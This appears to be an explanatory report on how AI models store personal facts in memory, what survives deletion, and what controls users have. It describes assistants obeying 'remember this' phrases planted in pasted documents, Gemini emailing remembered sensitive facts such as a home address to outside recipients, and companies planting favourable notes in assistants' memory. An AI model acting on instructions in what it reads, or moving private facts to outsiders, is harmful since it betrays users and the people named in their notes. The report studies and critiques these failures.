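Part of the gap may come from deduction rather than hidden storage. If the page records that a user has moved in with her partner, an assistant can answer a question about her relationship status without a separate note. Deduction can't explain the results for Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed none of the facts.

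In a second version of the test, the users pasted in emails and documents about themselves that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this". Copilot stored 65.1% of the facts, up from 39.8%, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Claude also stored half of the identifying details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after storing none in the first version. An assistant can evidently mistake a reminder in a document for an instruction from the user. The gaps in this version were 34.9 points for ChatGPT, 42.2 for Gemini, 18.1 for Copilot, 3.6 for Claude and 28.9 for Replika.

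Jarin and colleagues also tested whether remembered facts could be sent to outsiders. Of the five assistants, only Gemini would send emails by itself. When given prompts chosen to cause leaks, it put 59 of the 83 facts into at least one email to an outside recipient, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. They included a home address and an account of a miscarriage. Ordinary requests would presumably cause fewer leaks, but contextual integrity rules out this kind of movement between settings.

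### Why deleting a chat may not delete the note

Someone who regrets telling an assistant about an illness will probably delete the chat. This may not delete the assistant's note about the illness, because the assistant has already saved it in a separate store. ChatGPT's saved memories work this way.

A rewritten profile makes deletion harder, because one sentence may draw on a dozen conversations. Each new version also takes the previous profile M as an input, so a fact can persist long after its source is deleted. A program could avoid this by rebuilding the profile from the remaining chats after every deletion, but it would have to write the profile again each time. It could also link each note to its sources, as Zep and SoMem do, and remove the note once all its sources are deleted.

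Deleting only the note can fail too, because a background process may reread the chat and write the same note again. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They also have to remove it from the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

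In the last part of their test, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions, down from 35.0% when only the chats had been deleted. Copilot barely changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Claude fell from 10.1% to 0.6% and Gemini from 10.3% to zero. Replika still gave the right value in 13.4% of its answers.

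Some of these answers could be guesses, since a question about marital status or alcohol use has only a few likely answers. A comparison with accounts that had never received the facts would have shown how many were. But ChatGPT also returned a history of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which are hard to guess. Two days may also be too short, because OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. Copilot's controls may work only some of the time, since its results varied greatly between the two versions of the test. In the version with pasted documents, it gave the right value in only 1.9% of answers after deletion.

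### The controls that users have now

Claude comes closest to minimisation by default. Its memory is on for individual users, but Anthropic excludes health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. A user who wants Claude to remember a nut allergy would therefore have to find that setting first. With the setting on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive, and it doesn't go back over older chats. It never stores government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status, and it tells the user when it has declined to save something for this reason. Jarin and colleagues' tests may not reflect these rules.

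ChatGPT relies more on the user to decide which conversations to keep out of memory. A temporary chat doesn't create or update memories, doesn't appear in the chat history and isn't used to train OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose before the first message whether such a chat can read their existing memories. Zahn's *ChatGPT* (2026), a news report, dates this option to late August 2026. Users who don't want earlier memories to affect an answer have to select "Unpersonalized".

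For safety reasons, OpenAI can hold on to a temporary chat for as long as 30 days. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT can use for memory. The main weakness of temporary chats is that users have to know in advance that a conversation will turn sensitive. Someone who starts a regular chat to ask for dinner ideas may end up discussing an eating disorder in it.

In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI leaves the newer memory off by default and tells users not to enter protected health information when they use it. The newer memory is not off by default for ordinary users, who also discuss their illnesses with ChatGPT.

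Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) says that its assistant, Le Chat, saves useful information automatically but always shows when it is using a memory, with a link to the source. This makes an unwanted note easier to notice, because users don't have to look for it on a settings page. ChatGPT now has a similar feature, Sources, which can list the chats, files or memories behind an answer, though OpenAI says that it may not show everything. Le Chat also has incognito chats that don't use memory. Among the assistants that Jarin and colleagues considered, only Mistral's had memory off by default.

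Mistral AI also lets users export their memories and import memories from elsewhere. Someone who has spent a year correcting an assistant's notes can then change services without starting again, or take a copy and delete the original. However, an exported file is also the portable profile that worries critics, and it is easy to copy. Any stale or mistaken notes move with it, and the new service doesn't have the original chats to check them against.

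Users can also reveal less by changing what they type. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what an assistant might note down and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as revealing less about the user. Human annotators found that about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. Rewording works best for general questions, since some answers depend on personal details, as when a person with a nut allergy needs a safe recipe.

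Zaman and Hoque suggest a short notice in the chat, such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. When they tried ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice, it didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved a memory. They would also let users switch off notes for whole subjects, or have a small model on the user's device remove sensitive details before a message leaves it.

### Notes that someone else planted

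Outside text can also lead to false notes. When an assistant reads a web page, document or email for a user, something in the text may cause it to save a claim that she never made. The claim then looks like her own preference and can affect her conversations long afterward.

Companies have already tried to manipulate assistants' memory for marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) identified 50 distinct attempts in 60 days of email traffic to make assistants remember a company favourably, for instance as a trusted source. The attempts came from 31 real businesses, some of which gave health or financial advice. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

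Providers defend against planted notes by filtering suspicious instructions, separating outside text from the user's own requests and monitoring for new patterns. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Memory* that some defences help but remain brittle. Users can look through their notes and delete any they don't recognise. A notice at every save would make this easier, but it would have to cover ordinary preferences as well as sensitive subjects, because a planted brand preference looks harmless.

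### Most notes are mundane

The main reply to these privacy concerns is that the typical note is dull and useful. Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 ChatGPT users. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as learning Mandarin or wanting short replies with bullet points. Only 84 notes (0.7%) were in the most sensitive group, which included addiction, trauma and immigration status. Two notes contained working credentials that a user had pasted in to get help.

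Garimella's data apparently come from the same donated histories as the September study, which also had 766 users with notes, so the two don't confirm each other independently. Garimella's analysis was a first pass that took a few hours. It found that users had requested 0.6% of the notes, compared with 4.6% in the September study. Garimella used GPT-5 to look for signs of a request, while the September study searched users' messages for command words.

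If two-thirds of notes are harmless and they save people from repeating themselves, strict limits could do users more harm than good. The evidence that notes help an assistant follow preferences supports this argument. Garimella's figures show that most of the notes are harmless, but they don't show that users benefited from them. None of the four audits measured harm to real people, either. They counted what assistants stored or disclosed, and a sensitive note may do no damage if nobody misuses it.

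Counting by note also makes the risk look smaller than counting by person. The 84 most sensitive notes belonged to 46 people, or 6% of the users. Among the 577 users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% of the users' lists as a medium risk for identifying them and 13 lists as a high risk.

Asking for consent might also annoy users less than critics fear if the assistant asked only before saving sensitive notes. In Dash and colleagues' data, ChatGPT saved a note for about one message in eleven in the conversations where it saved any, so asking every time would soon annoy people. But only 7% of the notes contained specially protected data, or about two per person over at least three months of use. An assistant could save a preference for bullet points without asking and request consent only for something like an illness. It would have to recognise sensitive notes reliably, and GPT-4o's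 disagreements with the human annotators suggest that this isn't easy.

A user's consent doesn't cover the other people mentioned in the notes. Garimella found identifying information about someone else, such as children's names, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners, in 703 notes from more than a quarter of the users. These people don't know that the notes exist and can't ask for them to be deleted, so the only way to protect them is to store less. To help plan a dinner, an assistant needs a note that one guest can't eat gluten, but not the guest's name or diagnosis.
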